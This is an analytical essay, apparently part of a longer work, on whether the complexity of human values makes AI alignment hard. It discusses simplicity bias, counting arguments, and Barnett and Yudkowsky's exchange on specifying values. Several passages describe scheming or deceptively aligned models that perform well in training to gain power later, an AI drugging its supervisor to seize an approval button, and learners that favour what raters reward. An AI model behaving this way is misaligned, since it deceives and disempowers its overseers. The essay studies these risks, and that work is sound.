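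The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a method due to Lempel and Ziv, which resembles file compression and counts the new patterns in a string. Every function with a high probability had a low score. Probability also went with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, so the result didn't depend on one measure. It agrees with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

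P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, K̃(f) is a computable estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Any bias a network has must satisfy the bound, but the bound doesn't prove that the network is biased.

A bias towards simple functions in random networks would matter little if training removed it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, therefore varied the bias before training, using a type of network in which a wider spread of initial parameters weakens it. They trained each network until it gave the right answer on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other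 64.

The strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A prior that halves a function's probability for each extra bit cancels this growth, so the strongly biased network was about as likely to start with a complex function as with a simple one. Under a weaker bias, most of the probability goes to complex functions because there are so many more of them. So even under the strong bias, complex functions are improbable individually but not as a group, and B4 is only the claim that they are improbable individually.

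The strongly biased network also tended to learn functions simpler than the target. If the same were true of goals, a trained AI's values would tend to be simplified versions of the intended ones.

### From functions to goals

Larger networks show signs of the same bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues found it in a network that labelled 1,000 photographs, and Mingard and colleagues found that weakening the bias increased errors on photographs and handwritten digits. These networks are far smaller than language models. Mingard and colleagues think that simplicity bias plays an important role in models such as GPT-4 but that other biases probably account for much of the recent progress.

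Training can also overcome the bias towards simplicity when the examples require a complex function. A function that gives wrong answers on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of about 1 in 38,000 of fitting 100 random examples, and about 10^-46 of fitting 1,000. Language models have learned an enormous amount of irregular detail this way. But if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, which one the AI learns depends on the prior. B4 could therefore be true of an AI's goals even though the AI has learned very complex facts.

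*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives one reason the bias towards simplicity might extend to goals. If a simpler goal takes fewer parameters, it leaves more of them for other work that raises the model's reward. Carlsmith adds that another common explanation of the bias applies poorly to goals. On that explanation, networks may learn well because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a preference for simple hypotheses helps find the true one. But unless some form of moral realism is correct, there is no true goal for such a preference to find.

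The experiments also do not settle what a goal's simplicity should be measured against. Any distribution over parameters can serve as a code in which likely functions have short descriptions, and Carlsmith suspects that this makes some theoretical results on simplicity bias nearly empty. The Lempel-Ziv results are more informative because that measure was not built from the network's own distribution, but they concern networks with random parameters. Developers who train a language model to follow instructions start from parameters that already encode a detailed world model, so a goal that reuses an existing concept may need only a small change. The experiments therefore lend some support to a penalty for complexity, but they give no reason to think that training penalizes a pretrained model's goals for their absolute complexity.

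### Simplicity in the AI's own concepts

Soares accepted much of this in a forum exchange. He agreed that speaking simply of algorithmic complexity is misleading here. He wrote that the important question is whether the right concept of value is simple in the language that specifies the AI's own concepts, which the AI forms from everything it has observed. Value might be complex in an ordinary formal language but simple relative to those observations. In that case, Soares said, he would conclude that value was complex but that this turned out not to be a great obstacle to alignment. He doesn't particularly expect that outcome.

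Let V be our values and W the AI's world model. The original argument sets the chance of getting V without steering at about 2^-K(V). If the process that forms goals can use W, the chance is instead about 2^-K(V|W). The two complexities are related by

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c

where c is a small constant. K(V) can therefore be huge while K(V|W) is tiny, provided W contains the difference. Suppose that V takes a million bits to write out:

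| What the world model contains | Bits needed beyond it | Chance without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to human values | 1,000,000 | 10^-301,030 |
| A concept of them with 1% of the bits wrong | about 81,000 | about 10^-24,000 |
| The exact concept, among a billion equally likely ones | about 30 | 1 in a billion |

The chance in the last row is still low, so C1, the claim that an AI is unlikely to have human values without skilled intervention, remains true. But the complexity of our values no longer explains why, because if "diamond" is another of the billion concepts, an AI is just as unlikely to end up wanting diamonds.

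In the middle row, the 81,000 bits specify which 10,000 of the million bits to correct. Soares's doubts concern this case. He doesn't think language models provide much evidence yet about whether their concepts are compact or correct, and he points out that monkeys have no concept of inclusive genetic fitness. His opponent replied that a model that understands human text must understand human concepts, since these are what the words mean, and that monkeys can't reason about unobservable things such as genes and have never had the relevant evidence. This is a good reply for concepts such as "friendship" or "harm", but it is less convincing if V means what people would value after long reflection, because nobody has written that down. Small errors may also be acceptable, in which case the flawed concept is good enough and the last row applies instead.

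All of this assumes that the process that forms an AI's goals can use its world model. In the story about growing meat, a file on Alice's computer described the right genome, but her cells couldn't use it. A neural network is more hopeful, because the same training process adjusts both the parameters that hold a concept and those that influence action. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that training could make a concept a goal by reusing its parameters, with very little added complexity, though he isn't sure how to estimate how much.

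### When goals form

A world model grows during training, so K(V|W) depends on when the AI acquires its goals. For example, an agent that learns from scratch by playing a video game for reward would have a world model that covers walls, enemies and coins but contains nothing about human beings. If it formed lasting goals at that stage and learned about people only later, it would have had no human concepts to reuse, and B4 would apply in nearly its original form.

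Soares describes an extreme version, a mathematically simple "seed" AI that has grown with very little exposure to humanity. He grants that this possible reason for pessimism won't apply to language models, but he doesn't recall people relying on it in the past. As he remembers the debate, they assumed that an AI could learn what it needed to know about value.

Developers of language models reverse the order by pretraining on human text first, so a model already has concepts such as honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest. This difference from the game-playing agent moves such a model from the top row of the table to one of the lower two.

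The order of events after pretraining could still matter. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model that first learns a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as collecting gold coins during the current training run. Later, the model comes to understand how its training works. Training could then improve its performance either by replacing the substitute with a correct pointer to what the developers want or by extending the substitute to all future runs. With the second change, the model would behave well because good behaviour now lets it collect more coins later. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier to make. The model would then understand the intended goal but still pursue a goal it acquired earlier.

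Carlsmith notes that training can also push against long-term goals of this kind. Before a model understands that it is in training, such goals will sometimes lead it to sacrifice immediate reward, and training will penalise them when they do. Pretraining on human text gives a model human concepts early, but it doesn't determine whether the model acquires a lasting goal before or after it understands that it is in training.

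### Counting possible goals

Pessimists also often expect an AI to end up with the wrong values because there are so many wrong values it could have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, but only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to believe that training selects strongly for those goals, we should expect the AI to have others.

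Carlsmith examines a version of the argument about schemers, AIs that perform well in training to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming must want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over a long enough future, because any of these goals gives it a reason to do well now. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible goals for schemers than for other models.

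Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, on the blog AI Optimists. They note that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers on all the examples. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks succeed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that training can also reach bad solutions. They deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and the parameters of these networks were usually close to those of networks that had learned properly.

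Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die is equally likely to land on each face only because its makers designed it that way, and it almost never comes to rest on a corner, although that is also a possible position. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

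Hubinger answered that they should have counted programs, not functions. He agreed that counting functions predicts that networks merely memorise. But suppose every program is a file of 1,000 bits, and the data are points on a straight line. If a program for the line needs 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 files contain it. If a program that memorises the points needs 600 bits, only 2^400 files contain it, fewer by a factor of 2^500. Counting files gives the simplicity prior, for the same reason that coin tosses do. A commenter under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) likewise noted that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse counting functions.

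Belrose found this version even worse. She argued that it describes an idealised learner that nobody could build, then assumes that the conclusions apply to gradient descent, the very different method developers use to adjust a network's parameters in small steps. Hubinger said he would happily count settings of a real network's parameters, but that nobody understands them well enough to do this effectively.

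Valle Pérez and colleagues had already done something close to counting parameter settings for a very small network. They drew settings at random to estimate what share of them gives each function, and simple functions came up far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count parameter settings. It does show that the number of possible goals tells us little until we know how likely training is to produce each one. Another critic of their post agreed that nobody can simply assume equal probabilities.

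Once goals have weights, it is unclear what counting them adds. A later participant compared this with a lottery, where counting losing tickets works because every ticket has the same chance. He also cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin's position varied in a few percent of training runs, the agent learned to collect it, even though countless strange goals also fitted those runs. The reply was that an AI capable of scheming, unlike the game-playing agent, can give the right answers in training whatever its goals are.

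Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has goals to count. They think behaviour comes first, and people use "goal" to summarise patterns in it. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given more plans to choose from, the planner would favour oddities, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than a plot to blackmail the administrator. One critic replied that humans do seem to have internal goals, and sometimes scheme, even if those goals are only patterns in their brains.

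Carlsmith doesn't rely on a strict count either. He writes that if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, we can infer little about where he ate from there being ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. A count also leaves out how strongly training selects among goals. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities could offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He gives weight to a looser argument, which he calls hazy and unprincipled. On this argument, many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level AI with coherent goals, trained by ordinary methods on long, varied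 tasks. Wheaton argues for less than 1% in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

### Holding a goal or pointing to it

Hubinger's talk compares three kinds of model that would all perform well in training. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?*, had explained them with an analogy about a God who wants people to do his will. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects to go to heaven. Likewise, the first kind of model has the intended goal itself, the second has a pointer to a description of that goal, and the third has a different goal that it serves by complying.

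Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its planning method and its goal, and assumes that the first two are the same in every case. A model like Jesus then has to store the intended goal in full, although its world model already describes it. A model like Luther needs only a pointer to that description. A model like Pascal can have any long-term goal, including the simplest. Hubinger also argues that there is only one possible model like Jesus, more like Luther, because several pointers may work equally well, and still more like Pascal.

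One critic objected that even the first class is large in a real network, because many parameter settings compute the same thing. Another objection is that a Pascal must also represent in detail what the developers want, and keep track of it, or it would perform badly in training. So it must still encode the complex intended goal, even though its own goal is simpler.

Carlsmith makes the same point and tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer would save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the total. A schemer that didn't need the concept would save no more than that, but every capable model needs it. The schemer can therefore save only on the parameters used to point to a concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts,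 or about 10^15, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters. Carlsmith sees no clear reason why pointing to a complex concept should take more parameters than pointing to a simple one.

He weighs this against the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, such as working out that it should perform well for now. If that takes ten steps out of 10,000, it uses 0.1% of the available computation, which is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, even taking the larger saving. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation initial and hazy.

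Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects models. It is negligible as a share of a trillion parameters, but under a simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits simpler starts out about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training picks models in proportion to such a prior, while Hubinger comes close to assuming it. The experiments on small networks favour Hubinger, but only for functions and random initial parameters.

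Carlsmith mentions a prediction that could help settle the question. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took made no difference, schemers should end up with the simplest long-term goal their world models could express. In his example, that goal is maximising hydrogen, so a model trained only to collect gold coins would pursue hydrogen even though it had played no part in training. He doubts this prediction, and thinks that if goals related to training are simpler for a model to adopt, the intended goal should benefit too.

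## The argument from the difficulty of pointing

The argument from pointing shares A1, A2, B1 and B2 with the argument from absolute complexity, so it starts from the same complex values and the same wish to influence which values an AI ends up with. In paraphrase, it continues:

B′3. The more complex our values are, the harder it is to point at them.

B′4. The harder it is to point at our values, the more work it takes to get them into an AI.

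C′1. So the more complex our values are, the more work it takes to get them into an AI.

C′2. Since our values are complex, it would take a lot of work to make an AI pursue them.

The commenter who wrote out these steps was guessing at the argument Barnett thought he was attacking. The conclusion is milder than C2 because a developer with enough money and patience can do a lot of work, whereas a process that nobody can steer will almost certainly miss a complex target.

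### How much work

B′3 and B′4 together imply C′1. But C′1 is only the claim that more complexity means more work, and C′2 depends on how much more. One way to estimate this is to use Yudkowsky's example of people entering an AI's preferences as yes-or-no answers. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need about 2,800 hours to enter a million bits, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. That would cost far less than training a large language model.

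The estimate assumes that somebody knows which million questions to ask. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how this assumption could fail. In its example, a system has learned from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes and asks its operators about whatever the examples left unclear. It might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers would lose interest long before it asked whether happy people need to have brains. The answer to that question takes one bit, but the search for it among all the irrelevant questions could be long even if the full list of answers were short.

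B′4 has a different weakness, which is that "point" has two meanings. In B′3, pointing at our values means picking them out from everything else an AI might be told to pursue. When Soares calls pointing the larger part of alignment, he means aiming a powerful mind at any target at all. Getting our values into an AI takes both kinds of work, but complexity affects only the picking out. In Barnett's caricature of MIRI's position, aiming is 99% of the problem and choosing the right values is 1%. If those figures were correct and the work of picking out were proportional to complexity, doubling the complexity of our values would add about 1% to the total work.

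### Writing values down and referring to them

B′3 is plausible when programmers have to write the values out themselves. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then have a more intelligent system produce as much of it as possible. Soares considers three measurements of human-shaped objects: how many look happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Almost everything that has looked like a happy human so far has been about two metres tall and has mattered morally, so the count has been a reasonable guide. But the count is highest when the objects are tiny and morally worthless. Hibbard's system would fill the world with tiny mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, a flaw he later acknowledged. Each additional thing that people care about is another measurement the programmers have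 to remember, so a longer list gives them more chances to fail.

But people often refer to complex things briefly. Two companies can put a contract under French law with one sentence, although French law fills many volumes. If the law doubled in length, the sentence would not need to change. This works because the law already exists and a court can look it up. B′3 is therefore doubtful wherever something already contains our values in a form that people can cite.

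Soares observes in his paper that nobody can write a rule by hand that reliably recognises a cat in a video, but people can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples. Although a cat is complex to define, the person training the system only has to supply labelled videos. Soares proposes the same indirect approach for values.

### Barnett's function

Barnett thinks language models are making it possible to point to human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he describes value identification as the problem of specifying a function that reflects human values closely enough for an AI to optimise it safely. The function should match ordinary people's judgements of outcomes fairly accurately, and people should be able to see and use its ratings.

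*What is ambitious value learning?* sets a different standard for a similar problem. It asks for a definition of the behaviour people want from an AI, even if using it would require infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human. Such a definition could be exact but impossible to run. Barnett wants something people can run, and he accepts roughly human-level accuracy.

Barnett defends the human standard by returning to the story of the outcome pump, in which Yudkowsky writes of capturing all the judgements "you would make". Someone watching the building burn can make those judgements without years of reflection. Yudkowsky has also proposed a much higher ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett mostly interprets it as the best one could hope for after solving every part of alignment,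 and he does not think an AI has to meet it for people to survive.

An AI that understands human values isn't enough to solve value identification, because it might lie about them or keep silent. Two chess masters may both understand chess, but if one publishes a rating of every position and the other keeps his opinions to himself, a beginner can use only the first one's judgment to choose a move.

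Barnett claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 was already more like the first master. People could ask it ethical questions and get reasonable answers, and it generally did what they meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate solution, though not a complete one. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that handled both images and text whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as a value function. He offered to consider a bet with anyone who doubted that systems in the near future would judge outcomes about as reliably as humans.

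In his 2024 comment, he argued that an AI would then only have to care about "this function", which programmers can refer to in a few words. If the function is stored in a file F, our values V might have an absolute complexity of a million bits, while K(V|F), their complexity relative to the file, would be a few dozen bits. More complex values would need a larger file but not a longer reference. B′3 would then fail, leaving C′1 unsupported.

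Barnett grants that human values are too complex for anyone to write a utility function by hand. He thinks we can infer little else from this complexity about whether alignment is hard, because developers can have an AI learn the values instead.

C′2 might still be true in one sense, since it took a great deal of work to write and collect the text from which GPT-4 learned about human values. But people did almost all of that work for other reasons, so it would add little to the work needed for alignment.

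### Whether a language model is such a function

Barnett based his claim on how GPT-4 behaved in use, and his post does not report how often GPT-4's ratings matched human ones. Later models have strengthened the modest part of his claim. General-purpose models now routinely accept images, as he expected, and developers often use one model to grade another's answers. A year after the post, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He thought they did not behave much like the AI people had imagined around 2015, which was told to make as many paperclips as it could and did so regardless of everything else. One reviewer of his post considered GPT-4 conclusive evidence that a model can extract approximate human values, and thought GPT-3 had already been an important sign.

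Another participant in the 2024 exchange thought it was too early to call the problem solved. They would not use any language model of the time as the standard for an AI's goals, because users could trick the models into ignoring their training, and the models invented facts and reasoned unreliably about unusual cases. Future models might not have these faults, but the participant did not want to assume so.

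Models are hard to test on unusual cases because, as De Font-Reaulx points out, people can communicate only some of their values. A second value function could agree with ours about every outcome we can describe a preference for and disagree about the rest. So even if a model passed every test based on human judgements, we would not know how it would evaluate an outcome that nobody has thought of.

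This creates a difficulty for Barnett, who wants a function that an AI can optimise safely and counts human-level judgement as adequate. An ordinary person judges ordinary outcomes well enough but might misjudge the extreme ones that a powerful optimiser would seek out, so a model could match human judgement and still be unsafe to optimise. Barnett can reply that Yudkowsky's story requires only a person's own judgements. That is a fair point about what people at MIRI once demanded, but it doesn't show that the function would be safe to optimise.

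Rating a description is also different from rating an outcome. Suppose a model reads that an old woman is now outside a burning building and far from the flames. It rates the outcome highly, as any decent person would. But the same description fits an outcome in which an explosion has killed her and thrown her body out of the building. To use the model as a value function, developers would also need a way to produce descriptions that leave out nothing important.

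*Complexity of value* warns that if values have no simple core and an AI still seems to produce right answers without a source to learn them from, it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Barnett's distinction between a usable function and mere understanding depends on ruling this out, since a dishonest model is one of his own examples of understanding that people can't use. The warning applies less to GPT-4, however, because it had learned from an enormous amount of text in which people express and argue about their values.

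### Whether anyone held the argument

Barnett also makes the historical claim that people at MIRI expected specification to be hard in its own right and gave the complexity of value as a reason. In their MIRI paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm consider programming an AI to want what we want before it becomes too powerful to control, but say that what we want is, unfortunately, difficult to specify.

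*Complexity of value* comes even closer to C′2. It says that building a good AI is foreseeably hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This clause, which Barnett emphasised in his 2024 comment, is the clearest evidence that somebody held the argument from pointing.

But the entry's thesis allows for "meta" solutions, and a reply under the entry includes among them an AI that learns from labelled data and asks about ambiguities. According to the entry, learning is still likely to run into trouble. If the full specification takes 1,000 bytes, the examples may leave 50 of them undetermined, and those 50 could be the ones that matter. This worry is about fragile values and incomplete data, and a larger or better chosen set of examples could remove it without making the values any simpler.

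Another Arbital page, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, contradicts B′3 as a general claim. It considers a rule, ΔU, that would output our values V after taking in all the available evidence. The page's writers found it plausible that the shortest such rule is much shorter than the shortest direct description of V. If E is the evidence, the quantities are related by

K(V) ≤ K(ΔU) + K(E) + c

where c is a small constant. Suppose V takes a million bits and the rule takes 10,000. The evidence then has to supply roughly the other 990,000, and a record of what people have written and done contains far more than that. Making V more complex would require more evidence but not necessarily a longer rule.

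The same passage adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule. A short rule can be very hard to find, like the cryptographic key in the earlier example. The writers therefore had a reason to expect value identification to be difficult that had little to do with the complexity of our values.

Soares's writings follow the same pattern. *The Value Learning Problem* first appeared as a technical report. According to a May 2016 note in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a workshop had accepted a revised version, which is the 2016 paper Barnett cites. In one section, Soares argues that programmers can't directly specify valuable goals, and in the rest he considers how an AI might learn them. He describes a system in which programmers mark part of the AI's world model as the model of its operator and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences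 from that part. In principle, this would capture the full complexity of human value without programmers having to write it out or assemble exactly the right examples. He thought this ability was critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on.

MIRI's research agenda also treated specification as one problem among several. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has a section titled "Value Specification" that takes up about two pages, compared with about five on designing highly reliable agents.

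*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk, gives two explanations for the flood caused by Mickey Mouse's broom. The first is that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about, which fits the argument from pointing. The second, found in the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, concerns how the broom pursues its objective. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can use spare resources to become slightly surer, so it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak. This problem would remain even if Mickey cared only about having a full cauldron, which is a simple goal.

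In the same talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's search for actions to the resulting objective. He added that a better learning process would let people be less precise about what they value. So he thought it was hard both to identify values and to aim an AI at them, as Barnett says, but he also thought that learning could make it less laborious to point an AI at complex values.

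### The genie and the seed

"The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answers an argument by Richard Loosemore, who thought that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. He argues that this doesn't help, because the makers must write the goals of a much weaker "seed" AI before any superintelligence exists to advise them. The essay's title became the usual reply to people who cited GPT-4.

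Bensinger argues that even an instruction to adopt friendly values later, once the seed is clever enough to understand what "friendly" means, has to be written in code, and the seed may not yet understand it. The programmers must supply criteria that they think indicate friendliness, and if one criterion is slightly wrong, the later system will aim for the wrong thing. He suspects that teaching a machine to understand sentences in general could be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

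Barnett takes Bensinger's essay as evidence that MIRI worried about specification. In his reading, the genie cares about the function it was given but not about what its makers meant, so it maximises that function against their intentions. The essay supports this reading, although its title suggests it is only about motivation. One forum commenter objected that an argument about a hand-coded utility function doesn't apply to language models at all.

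The order in which AI gained its abilities explains much of the disagreement. Barnett guesses that people at MIRI expected machines to master natural language only shortly before they reached human-level intelligence, too late for anyone to use that ability in alignment. In 2010, someone suggested to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he praised the remark as a tagline. Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that systems as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 would arrive before AI could match humans in science generally.

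This weakens the essay's case that specification is hard, because developers can now ask a system that is far from superintelligent what "friendly" means and use its answer while they still control the system. It does not affect Bensinger's separate point that understanding an instruction does not give a system a reason to follow it.

### What has to get inside the AI

One of Yudkowsky's replies to Barnett was that a perfect evaluator would not change the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. This is correct, and it is why the argument from absolute complexity survives Barnett's objection. But the reply does not defend B′3. That premise is about how hard it is to pick V out, and a file containing V makes that easy.

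Barnett might add that copying a million bits into an AI is trivial, since computers routinely copy much larger files. But a file in an AI's memory need not influence what the AI wants.

Yudkowsky also granted that the evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said these approaches could not be used while no one knows how to aim an AI at any target at all. If he is right, C′2 may well be true, since making an AI pursue our values would take a lot of work. But making an AI pursue diamonds would also take a lot of work, so the complexity of our values would not be the reason for the difficulty.

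Another participant pointed out that people have little trouble getting machines to compute very complex functions, including ones that judge right and wrong. They thought the main difficulty, if there was one, was getting such a function to serve as the AI's values. Someone replied that this is the problem and that nobody in the discussion seemed to say otherwise. The two sides disagreed less on this narrow question than the tone of the exchange suggests.

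### Seizing the button

Barnett had written that programmers could hook the function up to an AI directly. Yudkowsky objected that the function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person who presses a button to signal approval. An AI that experimented to find out what controls the button would discover that it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. The regret button in Yudkowsky's original story fails in a similar way, because any outcome in which the button stays unpressed meets the pump's condition.

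How serious the objection is depends on what the AI wants. It might want the signal itself, or it might use the function to rate the outcomes it predicts and then choose the best one. The difference shows in a made-up choice between two plans:

| Plan | Approval signal the AI would receive | Function's rating of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 10 | 10 |
| Drug the supervisor and hold down the button | 1,000 | −1,000 |

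An AI that pursues the signal chooses to drug the supervisor, whereas an AI that uses the function to evaluate each outcome chooses the cure, because a good function rates a world of drugged supervisors very low. Soares drew the same distinction in his 2015 report. He warned that a system rewarded through a signal would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control of the signal, and he concluded that its goals have to refer to outcomes. Barnett's function rates outcomes, so Yudkowsky's example is not a decisive objection to every use of it.

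It has more force against developers' usual method of turning ratings into rewards and training on them. Both kinds of AI would earn high rewards as long as neither could get at the button, so developers could not tell from the rewards alone which kind they had trained. Replacing the person with a machine does not remove the problem. A commenter under Bensinger's essay argued that an AI seeking the signal would treat a circuit inside its own computer as it had treated the person, and try to set the relevant pin or memory cell directly. Another commenter added that it would then have a reason to keep humans away from the hardware.

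Barnett answered that Yudkowsky seemed to assume that any scheme like iterated amplification would fail. In such schemes, people use AI assistance to supervise the training of more capable systems. Barnett expects supervisors to be able to stay in control and judge an AI's outputs accurately. He argues that evaluating something tends to be easier than producing it, and that people can use tools with no goals of their own to help them evaluate and monitor an AI. He also guessed that if Yudkowsky had made specific predictions about such matters, most of them would have been less accurate than those of Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Yudkowsky replied that he had many disagreements with proposals of Christiano's kind, but that he had written his story before them and it was not about them.

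Barnett's guess about predictions carries little weight, because it concerns forecasts that Yudkowsky had not made. His point about evaluation is stronger. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and only a minute to check, and a supervisor with good tools may be able to check far more than they could produce.

Some outputs can affect the person who checks them. Soares considers a superintelligent system that searches for moral arguments people will find convincing. In everyday life, an argument that persuades clever and sceptical people is often valid, but a powerful search might find one that is invalid and extremely persuasive. The supervisor would have to read the argument to label it, and reading it might make them label it wrongly. A tool that found the flaw before the supervisor read the argument could prevent this, but the supervisor would then rely on the tool's criteria for what counts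 as a valid moral argument.

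## How a short pointer can pick out the wrong thing

Suppose an AI has a million concepts and each is equally easy to refer to. Picking out any one of them, however complex, takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. "What is good for people" therefore takes no more bits than "triangle". Barnett's objection to the argument from pointing is strongest in this case. But "what people call good" and "what raters reward" are presumably among the million concepts too, and each of them also takes about 20 bits to pick out.

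The three concepts agree about most ordinary outcomes and disagree about others:

| Outcome | What is good for people | What people call good | What raters reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine that works | High | High | High |
| A popular tonic that slowly damages the liver | Low | High | High |
| A program that fails in use but looks right to the raters | Low | Low | High |

The length of a pointer depends on how many alternatives there are, so it doesn't show whether the pointer picks out the right one. A ten-digit telephone number is about 33 bits long whether it reaches the intended doctor or, because one digit is wrong, a stranger.

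A simplicity prior therefore gives all three concepts the same weight, and a learner has to choose between them on the evidence, which may favour the wrong one. Suppose raters score 1,000 outputs and misjudge ten of them. "What raters reward" fits all 1,000 scores, while "what is good for people" fits only 990. If the learner assigns each concept a 1% error rate, each mistake multiplies the odds in favour of "what raters reward" by 99. The ten mistakes together multiply the odds by about 10^20, or 66 bits of evidence for the wrong concept. If the raters made no mistakes, the two concepts would fit the scores equally well.

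### What a pointer needs

One commenter under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* objected that people's answers to moral questions differ from human values. The commenter was explaining the view of people at MIRI, who think an AI that optimised hard for approving answers would kill everyone. It is also probably somewhat easier to point an AI at approving answers than at the values themselves. The commenter thought more modest targets have the same problem, since people's answers to questions about corrigibility also differ from corrigibility itself.

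According to this commenter, a pointer to human values works only if a powerful AI has a concept that matches the human one, the rest of its mind can refer to that concept, and its search for plans actually refers to it.

An AI can predict people's behavior without having a concept of human values. The commenter considers a toy model that contains only low-level physics. By simulating every particle in a room, it could work out how the people there would answer any moral question. But a programmer who read its entire memory would find only data about particles, and locating "human values" in that data would be no easier than locating them in the physics of the real world.

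Even if an AI has the right concept, people may not be able to point to it. In another discussion, one participant expected English to solve this problem, because a capable AI will know very well what people mean by their words. Someone else doubted this and gave the example of a fusion power generator. An AI's deep model of such generators might cover only the most efficient way to achieve fusion, while the person asking for one also has safety precautions in mind. The English phrase would then pick out something very close to what the person wanted, but without the precautions.

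Even if the words pick out the right concept, the AI may not act on it. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximise how often they press a button, then promises to press it in return for a generator design. The AI may know exactly what they want and still supply a design with side effects that they will notice only after pressing the button. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that seizes the approval button illustrates the same failure. The participant who had relied on English replied that motivation was a separate problem. The distinction is reasonable, and Barnett makes a similar one, but a figure of 20 bits measures only the length of the pointer, not the work of making the AI act on the concept.

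### Valuing things in one's own model

An AI may also have no concept that matches the human one, however well it understands the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, analyses this possibility in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He starts by observing that people mostly value things they infer rather than things they sense. They infer a tree from the light that reaches their eyes, and happiness from a smile, which may actually be a grimace. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables.

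Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent that has a world model M and chooses the action a that maximises

E_M[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for the latent variables in the person's model, u is the person's utility function, and E_M is the average over everything the model considers possible. The person never needs to learn the true value of u. For example, someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether this is true. The person also does not have to think about every variable, because making a decision requires only working out what it would change. People can therefore value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about.

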